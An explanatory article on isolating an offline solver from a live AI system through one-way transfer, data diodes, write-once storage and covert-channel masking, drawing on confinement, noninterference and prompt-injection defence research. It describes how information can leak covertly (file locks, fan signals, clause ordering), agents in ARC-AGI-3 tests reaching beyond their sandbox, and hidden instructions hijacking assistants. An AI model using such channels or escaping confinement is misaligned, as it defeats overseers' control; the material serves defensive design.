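# Isolating an offline solver from a live AI system: one-way transfer, write-once storage and no network sockets

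## What is an isolated offline solver, and what is it meant to prevent?

An isolated offline solver is a program that works on a problem from a running AI system but has no connection to that system, any network or other programs. It is meant for cases where a deployed AI system encounters a problem that its operators do not want it to work on while it has access to tools, users and a network. The operators remove the material from the system, reduce it to a bare formal statement and pass that to the solver. The answer comes back by a separate route, where people or a checking program can inspect it before anyone uses it.

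No standard defines this arrangement, and no publication appears to describe all of it under one name. Most of its parts come from computer security, while others come from research on containing advanced AI and from the sandboxes (closed-off environments for untrusted programs) in which companies now run AI agents. Claims about the whole arrangement are therefore inferences from parts designed for other purposes.

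### From the live system to the solver and back

A factory's scheduling agent is an example of a live system, meaning a deployed AI system connected to users, tools or networks. It reads work orders, writes to a shared calendar and messages technicians. Suppose it must place three maintenance jobs in two time windows, and no two jobs may share a window. A person can quickly see that this is impossible, since two windows hold at most two jobs. But an agent that is supposed to finish the task could open a third window in the calendar or cancel a job. Either would make the problem solvable by changing the factory it describes. With three hundred jobs, nobody can see the answer at a glance, and the operators may want to know whether a schedule exists without giving the system that works it out any power over the calendar.

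So the agent stops, and its notes, the work orders and the calendar extract stay in a quarantine store until the operators release a reduced version. The live system should lose access at this point, because otherwise it could keep editing the material in quarantine.

A separate program, the exporter, reads the store and writes an abstracted artifact, which is a file in a fixed formal format that keeps the structure of the problem and drops names, free text and context. In this example, the artifact would include three numbered jobs, two numbered windows and the rule against sharing, but leave out the name of the pump, the technician's telephone number and the reason for the hurry.

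The exporter puts the artifact on write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete a record, either for a set period or permanently. The artifact then crosses the boundary in a single one-way transfer, called a crossing. A person can carry the storage medium across an air gap, where no network link connects the two machines, or the operators can install a data diode, a device whose hardware carries data in only one direction.

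The solver sits on the far side and may be a logic or constraint solver or a trained model. It can read the artifact but not write to it. It has no sockets (the operating-system objects through which programs send and receive network or local messages) and no other inter-process channel, such as a pipe or shared memory. For the factory, it should report that no schedule exists. That report leaves by the return path with a certificate, which is a proof or solution that a small separate program can check. A person must then decide which job to postpone.

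The closest match in current engineering advice is a sample isolation contract in AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation*. It allows one fixed program image and one read-only input to enter, one selected artifact to leave, and no direct network traffic. The page warns that a mount, proxy, credential or export path changes the contract even if the product is still called a "sandbox". By that reasoning, the trusted base (the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the isolation to hold) includes both the exporter and the return path.

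### Four threats

Cutting a solver's connections deals with the threat that it might act on the outside world. A small, recent example of this threat comes from tests on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In an early test setup, the agent's container had internet access. According to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), one run with GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material. An older GPT-5.4 run appears to have started a second game client, where an agent can try out moves beyond the official protocol. Other runs searched the web and found nothing useful. There was one clear case of leakage and no damage, but the task was only to play a game.

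Cutting the solver's connections does not stop a live system from steering the solver through its input. If the solver is a language model, a sentence in a work order can act as an instruction. If it is a logic program, a malformed file may trigger a bug in its parser. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) describes a related defence that splits an agent into a planner, which receives only trusted input, and an executor, which handles everything else. A monitor keeps raw untrusted text away from the planner, and in benchmarks the success rate of injected instructions fell to 0%. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because benchmarks contain only known attacks. The exporter offers similar protection by letting no free text through, but it cannot correct a misstated problem. If the agent's notes omit the rule against sharing and the exporter relies on those notes, the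 solver will return a schedule that satisfies the problem it received but is useless.

Secrets can also leak along with the problem. The main protection is to remove names and context, which also gives the solver less to look up or exploit because it cannot tell where the problem came from. The ARC-AGI-3 experimenters removed the true game identifier from files, process arguments, environment variables and interface responses to limit what the agent could look up or exploit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) calls these measures engineering controls and "not a formal security proof", and notes that the agent could still edit its own configuration to switch web search back on.

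Finally, someone might act on a wrong answer. Isolation does not prevent this and may make it more likely, since the solver cannot ask what an ambiguous rule meant. Early work on "oracle AI", a confined AI that can only answer questions, met the same difficulty. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates such systems strictly safer than general AIs but notes that people remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering and dependence on the answers. When the problem is formal rather than an open question, a program can check the answer. Checking a proposed schedule is easy, but a claim that no schedule exists needs a proof, which is why the design includes a certificate.

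### The confinement problem

People worried about programs leaking data long before they worried about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the bad output as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will usually be no sign of it. Confinement means running the program so that it cannot pass the data on.

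Lampson listed several ways a service can leak data. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file, send it in a message or encode it in its bill. It can also leak data through files it can only read. Suppose the system doesn't let one program read a file while another writes to it. The service holds a file open to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0, and its partner learns the bit by checking whether it can open the same file for writing. They use two more files as clocks to stay in step. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk or memory, and another program can read the message from changes in the machine's speed.

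Lampson used the term "covert channel" for routes of that last kind, which nobody intended for communication. Later writers extended it to include tricks with stored data, such as the file locks.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He judged this "quite impractical", because on a shared machine even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A solver on its own hardware comes much closer to total isolation, since no hostile program shares the machine and can watch its disk use. Some of the leaks Lampson listed still apply. The solver must keep nothing from one problem to the next, and anyone watching the return path can see how long an answer took. For channels that have to stay open, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller rather than the confined program determines what goes into them. A modern version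 would fix the answer's format and release time.

Masking can hurt performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, while closing covert ones seems to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". A less demanding option, which Lampson also mentioned, is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* applies this approach to a whole AI data centre, and finds that tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second makes the defences substantially cheaper.

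Whether a low leak rate is good enough depends on the secret and on who is sending it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting the number of leaked bits does not limit harm once the sender is a capable learnt agent. Such an agent may pick out the most damaging fact in a record, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis, whereas an ordinary program has no reason to prefer that fact over any other fragment. If the receiver shares enough background to know which fact to expect, a single bit is enough to reveal it. By this argument, a limit on capacity protects the customer only if one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared background, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

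The argument is conceptual, and the experimental support that Schroeder de Witt cites for agents coordinating in this way is partly preliminary. It still matters for the choice of solver, because a conventional logic solver plausibly meets the condition that the sender is not strategic, while a large trained model may not. The factory's answer is only one bit, schedule or no schedule. If a checker requires a valid certificate, a model cannot set that bit freely, although it may still choose among several valid proofs or decline to answer.

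### How the air gap came into AI research

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), printed in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012, applies Lampson's problem to AI. It defines an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposes a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. Yampolskiy hopes that confinement might delay harm while people benefit from a superintelligent system. As an example of a covert channel, IAI's *The AI containment problem* says that an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code.

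*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy, addresses the testing of AI systems with human-level or greater intelligence. Such a system might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or win over its developers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same three researchers, says that an air gap, meaning disconnection from the network, is not enough. It doesn't protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring systems, or stop the AI from modifying the hardware and leaving something behind there. Similarly, if a hostile artifact corrupts an offline solver's machine, every later answer from that machine becomes suspect even though the air gap is intact.

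They proposed combining physical isolation with other kinds of barriers, such as restricted processes and virtual machines, so that one flaw would not compromise the whole system. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, which gave them reason to distrust any single barrier. They were also uneasy about graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. A conventional solver can usually run without a graphics processor, which is another point in its favour.

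The *Guidelines* also describe an early idea similar to the abstracted artifact. Babcock and colleagues suggest letting an AI interact only with a virtual environment or "some computationally well-defined domain", with as few clues as possible about the outside world. They thought hiding information was more feasible here than in ordinary security work, because the researchers control everything the contained system learns from.

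*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collected more than 50 such ideas in four levels of defence, with isolation from the outside world as one part of the third. Turchin expects any confinement to fail eventually and therefore recommends using a powerful system rarely. If each use carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand uses pass without a disaster about 90% of the time. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only illustrative, but because risk accumulates with each use, operators have a reason to count crossings and keep them few.

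### The live connection in ordinary use

Most work that joins language models to solvers tries to make the connection as smooth as possible instead of restricting it. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) links models to three families of solver through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The user states a problem in plain English. The language model builds a formal version piece by piece, and the software checks the result after each edit and returns any errors. When the model requests a solution, the whole system waits for the solver; a limit of 30 seconds was sufficient in Szeider's tests. The reply contains a status such as "sat" (a solution exists), "unsat" (none does) or "timeout", along with any values found and the time taken.

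*MCP-Solver* provides partial isolation. The Python code that the language model writes for the solver runs in a separate process without access to the file system or network, but that process is still linked to the live system. With the factory problem, the agent will receive "unsat" and can then delete the rule against sharing and get "sat" moments later. Szeider partly addresses this with a second language model in the test client, which compares the solution with the original problem statement. An earlier version also kept a memo file of modelling insights between sessions, which is useful for a chatbot but is the kind of memory that Lampson ruled out for a confined program.

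Szeider observed that an agent with a live link to the solver often notices a wrong solution and corrects its own formal model. An offline solver loses this advantage, so an error in the artifact may go unnoticed until the answer comes back, and each correction requires another transfer.

Several published designs fall between the two. *RAI Sandbox*, from the catalogue of responsible-AI patterns published by Australia's science agency, CSIRO, recommends running AI components in virtual machines apart from the rest of a system. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product inside a container on isolated infrastructure, with a file system that lasts only for the session. *Parallax* (2026) puts the agent and the trusted engine that carries out its requests into separate processes with no shared memory, but they exchange messages over a local connection.

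*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) comes closest to the offline solver in requiring the agent to supply proofs with its requests. A gate called the Airlock selects which requests to run, and each routine receives only an input that was fixed when the routine started. The agent typically runs in a sandbox whose only possible network route leads to its model provider. The paper's argument assumes this isolation, and the operators have to ensure it. The agent can also keep submitting requests throughout the work. An offline solver, by contrast, receives one artifact, and its answer leaves by a different route.

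## Why does the direction of data flow matter?

In the factory example, the artifact travels from the live system's side to the solver, and nothing comes back along the same route. This keeps the solver from influencing the live system, but it does not protect the solver, because the live system can still send it a misleading or malformed problem. Two sets of security rules from the 1970s, one for keeping secrets and one for keeping data trustworthy, help explain why one-way transfer cannot protect both systems.

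### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a mathematical model of a secure computer at a time when the US Air Force was worried about the security of time-sharing mainframes (METU, *Data Protection and Security*). The model gives each program and each file a secrecy level. A program may not read a file above its own level ("no read up"). It also may not write to a file below its level ("no write down"), because the program could copy a secret where people without clearance can read it. More exactly, a program that can read object o may write to object p only if C(o) ≤ C(p), where C is the secrecy level (CSUN, *Bell-La Padula Properties*). Information can therefore stay at its level or move up, but never down.

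Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) reverses these rules to protect integrity. The level of a program or file, i, now measures its integrity, or how far people can trust it. A program s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and may write to it only if i(o) ≤ i(s). A program therefore never reads data that is less trusted than itself or alters data that is more trusted. Biba proposed three policies, but according to Young's *Modeling Integrity*, only this one had much lasting influence.

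To protect the live system from the solver, the operators can give the solver the higher secrecy level. The solver may then read the artifact but may not write to the live system, because both are below it. Biba's rules give the same result if the operators give the live system the higher integrity level.

If they also wanted to protect the solver from bad input, Biba's rules would require the solver to rank above the live system, and the artifact could not cross at all. With both protections in force, no data could move in either direction. The arrangement therefore protects the live system by restricting the direction of data flow and has to protect the solver by other means, mainly the exporter's fixed format. Secrecy rules don't help either because, as Purdue's *Integrity* lecture slides explain, a program must read a secret before it can leak it but can introduce bad data without reading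 anything.

Engineers already use one-way links for both purposes. Military and intelligence agencies let data flow only from a less secret network into a more secret one, so secrets cannot get out. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which an electricity grid's control system sends measurements out to more open networks and no false command can come back in. In the solver arrangement, the live system corresponds to the grid's control system and the solver corresponds to the secret network.

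### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing files can miss other ways of passing information. In Lampson's file-lock example, a program sends bits by opening and closing a file it is allowed to read but not write. Rushby (1992) also notes in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that people can interpret access rules in ways that satisfy their wording but are obviously insecure.

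Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a different approach in 1982, which they called noninterference. They defined security by what each side can observe, whatever mechanism enforces it. Delete every action of one side from the history of the system, and the other side should see exactly what it saw before. In Rushby's notation, a system is secure if this equation always holds:

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

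Here α is any sequence of actions since the system started, a is a later action that someone takes to see the result, and dom(a) is the side that takes it. The function purge removes from α all actions by any side that must not influence dom(a), and test gives the output of a.

For the factory, let α consist of three actions: the live side exports the artifact, the solver reads it, and the solver works out that no schedule exists. The live system then looks at the calendar. Purging α removes both solver actions and leaves only the export. The solver does not interfere with the live system if the calendar looks the same after the full and purged histories, and if the same holds for every other history and everything else the live system can look at. Deleting the export would change what the solver sees, but the policy permits influence in that direction.

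Nobody can check every possible history one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" reduces the task to conditions on single steps:

- If two states look the same to one side, that side must get the same output from the same action in both.
- The two states must still look the same to it after the same next action.
- An action by a side that must not influence it must leave its view unchanged.

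A one-way link helps with the last condition because the solver cannot change anything on the live system's side. But the model has no clock, so a proof covers when an output arrives only if someone includes the arrival time in the model as part of the output.

### Why using the answer breaks the rule

If the live system can also read the solver's answer, the equation fails. After the full history, the output is "no schedule exists", but after the purged history there is no answer to read. Having a person carry the answer does not avoid this, because the person will postpone a job and the calendar will still change as a result of the solver's work. Any arrangement in which the answer has any effect must break noninterference somewhere.

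When influence runs in a loop, the operators can still choose where to interrupt it. Suppose the live system may influence the solver, the solver may influence a checker, and the checker may influence the live system. If these permissions were transitive, permission to influence one component would also cover every component that it may influence. The solver could then influence the live system directly, and the policy would forbid nothing. The policy must therefore be intransitive, so that the solver can influence the live system only through the checker.

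Rushby's main example of such a policy is a device that encrypts network messages. Readable text enters on one side, and the message body has to pass through the encryption unit. The header, which network switches need to read, goes through a separate bypass. Nothing may go straight from the input side to the output side. To express this, Rushby uses a definition by Haigh and Young in which whether an action is purged depends on what happens after it. In the factory, a solver action would stay in the history if the checker acted after it, because the solver may then have influenced the live system legitimately. If the checker did not act after it, the purge would remove the solver's action, and this should make no difference to the live system.

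The definition specifies only the route that data may take. Rushby notes that specifying what the components in the middle must do is a separate problem, so a checker that approved everything would still satisfy the policy. The mathematics of the route is also easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such policies was incorrect, and Rushby argues that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was also incorrect. He had a computer check the proof of his replacement.

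The arrangement is therefore a loop of separate one-way crossings: the artifact goes to the solver, the answer goes to the checker, and an approved answer goes back to the live system's side. The loop differs from an ordinary connection because somebody deliberately releases each artifact and the checker inspects each answer. If the operators installed two one-way links in opposite directions and automated both ends without a check, they would have built a two-way connection. Chan and Zhou raise a similar doubt about proposals to add a reverse channel to a one-way device, calling it "highly uncertain" whether such a device would keep its advantages over a firewall.

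### Diodes, firewalls and guards

A data diode sends data in only one direction because it lacks the hardware to carry data back. In a typical optical design, the sending side has only a transmitter and the receiving side has only a receiver, so an attacker who takes over the receiving computer still has no light source for sending data back.

A firewall can block all traffic in one direction, but it does this with a software rule on hardware that can carry traffic both ways. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software can change the rule, and an administrator can change it by mistake. Chan and Zhou add that data diodes usually contain little or no firmware, so they seldom need patches, and that diodes have received the highest assurance grade in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products.

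Most network software needs replies, which a diode cannot carry. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, opens each connection with an exchange of messages and then waits for acknowledgements. Commercial diodes handle this with a proxy program on each side. The sender's proxy imitates the receiver and acknowledges the data, then passes it over the one-way link. The second proxy imitates the sender. An acknowledgement from the first proxy therefore doesn't show that anything reached the far side.

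A diode also does not inspect the data it carries. A cross-domain guard is a system between two networks that checks each message, such as its sender, format and security label, and lets it through only if it passes. Early guards, from the late 1970s, removed sensitive material from data leaving classified systems, and one sent outgoing email through a human reviewer. In the solver arrangement, the exporter and the checker do this kind of work. Unlike a diode, a guard usually depends on software, so its designers try to keep the part that must work correctly as small as possible.

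### A diode from ordinary parts

Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one from parts that cost about $70. It joins two ordinary copper-to-fibre converters with an optical splitter. The splitter sends one copy of the sending converter's light to the receiving converter and another back to the sending converter's own input. Without this loop, the sending converter would detect no partner and would not transmit. Electrical tape covers the receiving converter's transmitter.

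The test computers were also connected by an ordinary network cable, which let the sender start and stop the receiving program during the experiments. That was reasonable for measuring performance, but anyone copying the design for isolation would have to remove the cable, because it bypasses the diode.

Story and den Besten sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data at a time and ran 10,000 transfers for each configuration. They compared three existing programs, netcat, UDPcast and lidi, with pydiode, which they wrote themselves. These are some of the results on Linux:

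| Program and setting | Complete transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, no error correction, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, strongest error correction tested, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, default 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, one copy, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, two copies, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

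Ten thousand successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, though they are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The tests covered only two kinds of computer, and one of them, the Mac mini, sometimes crashed after a day or more of continuous transfers, apparently because of an operating system fault.

In tests with a minimal program on Linux, 99.99% of lost packets were lost because the receiving program was too slow to empty its buffer, the area of memory where incoming packets wait. The diode caused almost none of the losses. Sending more slowly did not always help. When the receiver used a single thread to both read packets and write out the data, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with 99.61% at full speed. Using a separate thread to write the data largely solved the problem.

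Transfer speed hardly matters for an offline solver. Even if the factory's artifact listed every pair among three hundred jobs, its 44,850 lines would take up less than a megabyte. The size of the receiving software may matter more, since it belongs to the trusted base and handles whatever the other side sends. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code, while lidi has 3,592 but depends on libraries with another 887,355.

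### The cost of having no acknowledgements

On an ordinary connection, a receiver that misses a packet asks for it again. Across a diode it cannot ask, so the sender has to send enough extra data in advance. The simplest way is to send every packet several times. If each copy has probability p of getting lost, independently of the others, and the sender transmits N packets k times each, then the probability that at least one copy of every packet arrives is:

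(1 − pᵏ)ᴺ

If 1% of packets are lost and the sender transmits each of 10,000 packets once, the chance that they all arrive is practically zero. With two copies of each, the probability of losing a given packet is 1 in 10,000, and they all arrive only about 37% of the time. With three copies, that probability falls to 1 in a million, and the whole transfer succeeds about 99% of the time. Sending three copies triples the traffic, and the sender still can't detect a failed transfer.

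The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but Story and den Besten found that they come in clusters. In three failed transfers on a Mac, the receiver lost between 13 and 80 packets in a row. If the sender had transmitted three copies of each packet one after another, a gap that long could have included all three. pydiode therefore sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, so a copy of each packet survives even if 100 in a row are lost. A loss rate of 1% is pessimistic for a receiver that keeps up, though, because losses unrelated to a full buffer occurred only about once in 50 million packets.

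An incomplete artifact can be worse than none. If the lost packet contained the rule against sharing a window, the solver would return a useless schedule, just as if the agent's notes had omitted the rule. To detect such errors, pydiode ends each transfer with a digest, a short value calculated from all the data. The receiver calculates its own digest from what arrived, and the solver should not start unless the two match. The receiver cannot report a mismatch through the diode, so either a person on the solver's side has to notice it or the report has to leave by the return path.

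### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a compromise for cases where the sender needs confirmation that its messages arrive. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, consider a low-security system that sends messages to a high-security one. The link is unreliable without acknowledgements, but a hostile program on the high-security system can use them to leak secrets to the low-security system by varying when it acknowledges each message.

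The Pump is a trusted device between the two systems, with a buffer that holds up to n messages. It stores each message from the low side and acknowledges it, then delivers the message to the high side and waits for a separate acknowledgement. The low side never receives a message from the high side, only acknowledgements from the Pump. If the Pump keeps its buffer in permanent storage and numbers the messages, it can recover from a crash without losing any.

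The buffer alone does not close the timing channel. Two cooperating hostile programs can let the buffer fill up, after which the Pump can accept a new message only when the high side removes an old one. The high side can then signal a 0 to the low side by removing a message after the shortest possible time, or a 1 by waiting twice as long. These two delays carry about 0.69 bits per shortest acknowledgement time, and using more distinct delays raises the rate towards 1 bit.

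To limit this, the Pump averages the time the high side took to acknowledge its last m messages. It then delays its own acknowledgements to the low side by random amounts, so that they take about as long on average. In normal use the low side sends about as fast as the high side receives, so it loses little speed. When the high side slows down to send a signal, it raises the average and delays later acknowledgements too, which makes each further symbol slower to send and harder to read.

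Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this reduces the worst-case capacity from 1/O to 1/(nO) bits per unit of time, where O is the fixed time an acknowledgement takes and m is at least n. If an acknowledgement takes one millisecond, a buffer of 100 messages lowers the limit from 1,000 bits per second without these measures to 10. The estimate is not a complete proof, because they offer only a qualitative argument for an attack in which the high side signals by shifting the average itself, and say that they "feel" the bound still holds.

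The laboratory later built the device, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump*. *A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to networks, where it also has to limit denial-of-service attacks.

The Pump would reopen a small channel from the solver's side to the live system's side. At ten bits per second, this channel could carry 4,500 bytes in an hour of continuous traffic, and if Schroeder de Witt is right about strategic senders, a single bit could do harm. The Pump might be worth this risk for a steady stream of artifacts, particularly if its acknowledgements go to the exporter and the live system cannot observe them. For one small artifact, the operators can use a plain diode and send a few more copies. At a loss rate of 1%, again assuming independent losses, an artifact of 250 packets sent three times would fail to arrive complete about once in 4,000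 transfers. A fourth copy would reduce that to about once in 400,000.

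## What may leave the quarantine store?

Only the abstracted artifact may leave the quarantine store. Very little of the factory's stored material affects whether three jobs fit into two windows. The exporter has to pick out the relevant part and leave behind the secrets, instructions and clues around it.

### From work orders to a formula

The exporter could work in the following seven steps, which combine ordinary techniques and do not come from a published procedure:

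1. Select the rules that determine whether an answer is acceptable. The factory has three jobs, two windows and a rule that no two jobs may share a window.
2. Replace every name with a number. The table that matches numbers to names stays in the quarantine store, because people will need it to read the answer.
3. Drop all free text, including comments and file properties such as the author's name.
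4. Write the rules in a fixed grammar that allows only numbers and a few separators.
5. Put everything in a prescribed order and pad the file to one of a few standard sizes.
6. Validate the file with a separate program that reads it strictly, writes it out again from scratch and rejects it unless the two versions are identical.
7. Release the file at a set time, once a person has approved it. The exporter then seals it on write-once storage.

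For solvers that work with true-or-false variables, the usual grammar is a text format called DIMACS. Because the factory has only two windows, one variable per job is enough. Variable 1 is true if job 1 goes in the first window and false if it goes in the second. A DIMACS problem is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. "These two jobs differ" takes two clauses. For jobs 1 and 2, one clause requires at least one of them to be in the first window, and the other requires at least one of them not to be there. Three pairs of jobs therefore give six clauses:

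```
p cnf 3 6
1 2 0
-1 -2 0
1 3 0
-1 -3 0
2 3 0
-2 -3 0
```

The first line gives the number of variables and clauses. A minus sign means "not", and each 0 ends a clause.

Nobody could learn about the pump or the technician from this file, because the same lines could describe three exams in two rooms, or three neighbouring countries on a map with two colours. A solver can still use them to establish that no schedule exists and to write a proof for the return path.

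### How much can a formula hide?

The formula means the same thing whatever the order of its six clauses or of the two numbers within each clause, so anyone who controls the order can use it to send a message. There are 6! = 720 ways to arrange the clauses and 2⁶ = 64 ways to arrange the numbers inside them, which makes 46,080 versions of the formula. Choosing one of them conveys about 15.5 bits.

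A prescribed order removes this freedom, because only one of the 46,080 versions will pass validation. Without it, the amount of data the order could carry grows quickly with the size of the problem. For 300 jobs and two windows, the same rule gives 89,700 clauses, and their order could carry about 180 kilobytes, or roughly 30,000 words of plain text.

The exporter must also fix several other choices. DIMACS permits comment lines, which can hold any text. The exporter must also fix what each variable means. If "true" meant the second window for job 1 but the first window for the others, the clauses would change while the problem stayed the same. With three jobs, such switches produce four different formulas, which adds two bits. Numbering makes no difference in the factory example because the three jobs are interchangeable, but with 300 distinguishable jobs, the choice of which job gets which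 number can carry about 2,000 bits. The exporter can number the jobs at random, which destroys any message the live system tried to put in the numbering.

Formatting rules cannot remove information that is part of the problem itself. Suppose the live system decides which pairs among 300 jobs may share a window. Each of the 44,850 pairs then carries one bit, and the exporter cannot normalise these bits away because the solver needs them as constraints. The exporter's only option is to take the constraints from a source that the live system does not control, such as the factory's equipment records, instead of from the agent's notes.

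A file's size and timing can also carry information. Padding hides the original size from anyone who sees only the file's length, but a capable solver may recognise padding clauses if they share no variables with the real ones. If the exporter may release a file at any minute of the day, the choice of minute carries about 10.5 bits. A single daily slot reduces this to one bit, which is whether a file arrives that day.

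How much this matters depends on the solver. Changing the clause order may speed up or slow down a conventional logic solver, but only a trained model might detect a message in it.

### Limiting what a powerful solver knows

The idea of protecting people from a problem-solver by restricting its information predates current language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) considered a future in which AI systems can improve themselves without limit, nobody understands how they work inside, and commercial pressure ensures that people use them anyway. He wanted superhuman solutions to particular problems without creating a system that knows enough about the world to make plans in it.

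He proposed to start by having an AI system produce the most compact learner it can, as measured by minimum description length (MDL), the amount of information needed to specify it. A learner under pressure to be small would discard facts but keep its ability to learn, since facts take up space and a teacher can easily supply them later. It could not recover many of those facts unaided. Chinese vocabulary, for example, cannot be worked out by general reasoning, because the words are accidents of history.

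After that, people would control everything the learner is taught, which Drexler calls "knowledge metering". They could train one copy to prove theorems and another to design computers, without teaching either about politics or geography. Each copy would receive tasks and return results through a fixed interface, in forms such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. Each task would start from the same saved state, so the copy could not accumulate information from earlier tasks. This closes the leak through memory that Lampson described in 1973.

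Drexler's appendix describes something similar to the exporter. In his design for an engineering system, one component talks to the user and another turns the request into a formal, essentially physical description. Other components do the engineering from that description and take no part in the conversation. An "explanation generator" sends information the other way, telling the user when requirements are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy. Unlike the offline solver's single crossing, this exchange can repeat many times.

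Drexler cautioned that in some fields, the tasks carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world, and that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. He also wrote that the techniques cannot ensure safety alone, because someone could combine narrow specialists into a system with practically unlimited abilities. His plan assumes that developers can apply it before their systems become dangerous agents, while nothing is working against them.

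A conventional logic solver easily meets his conditions, since it starts with no information about the world. A language model trained on a large part of the internet fails the first condition. Removing the pump's name from the artifact keeps such a model from learning about this factory, but the model already has general information about factories from its training.

### Symbols in place of untrusted text

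Developers have tested a related separation in AI agents, where the usual worry is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in an email or web page it reads. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

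To summarise an email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, store it under a name such as VAR1 and get a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as VAR2 and shows it to the user on request. The privileged model receives only the two names. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model's output must be one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that it is and pass it to the privileged model.

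Numbers in the artifact serve a similar purpose to Willison's variable names, but the solver needs more information than the privileged model does. An assistant can forward VAR2 without any information about it, but a scheduler needs the information that job 1 and job 2 conflict. The exporter must therefore include the relations between symbols, and these can carry information or errors.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model can also write a summary that tricks the user into copying private data to a hostile website.

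*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several stricter variants. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files. It sends each file to a separate model, which may answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can at most get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting an actual invoice. Another pattern deletes the user's message once the system has turned it into a database query, so that its wording cannot affect the reply. An exporter that discards the agent's notes after extracting the constraints follows the same principle.

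Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do fewer things. The offline solver is an extreme case, because it can only return an answer.

### CaMeL and the cost of its policies

The dual-LLM pattern stops untrusted text from determining the assistant's actions, but the text can still change the data those actions use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes, and an instruction hidden there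 can make it return the attacker's address instead.

Google DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds tags to prevent this. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Each value also inherits the tags of any value it depends on. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow email only to addresses from a trusted source. In the example, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the user first.

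An exporter could tag constraints in the same way and keep the tags in the quarantine store. The operators could then see which clauses came from the equipment records and which came only from the agent's notes, and hold back the ones from the notes until someone has checked them.

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, messaging and travel, with hidden instructions planted in some of the data. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a rival defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw completed 59.

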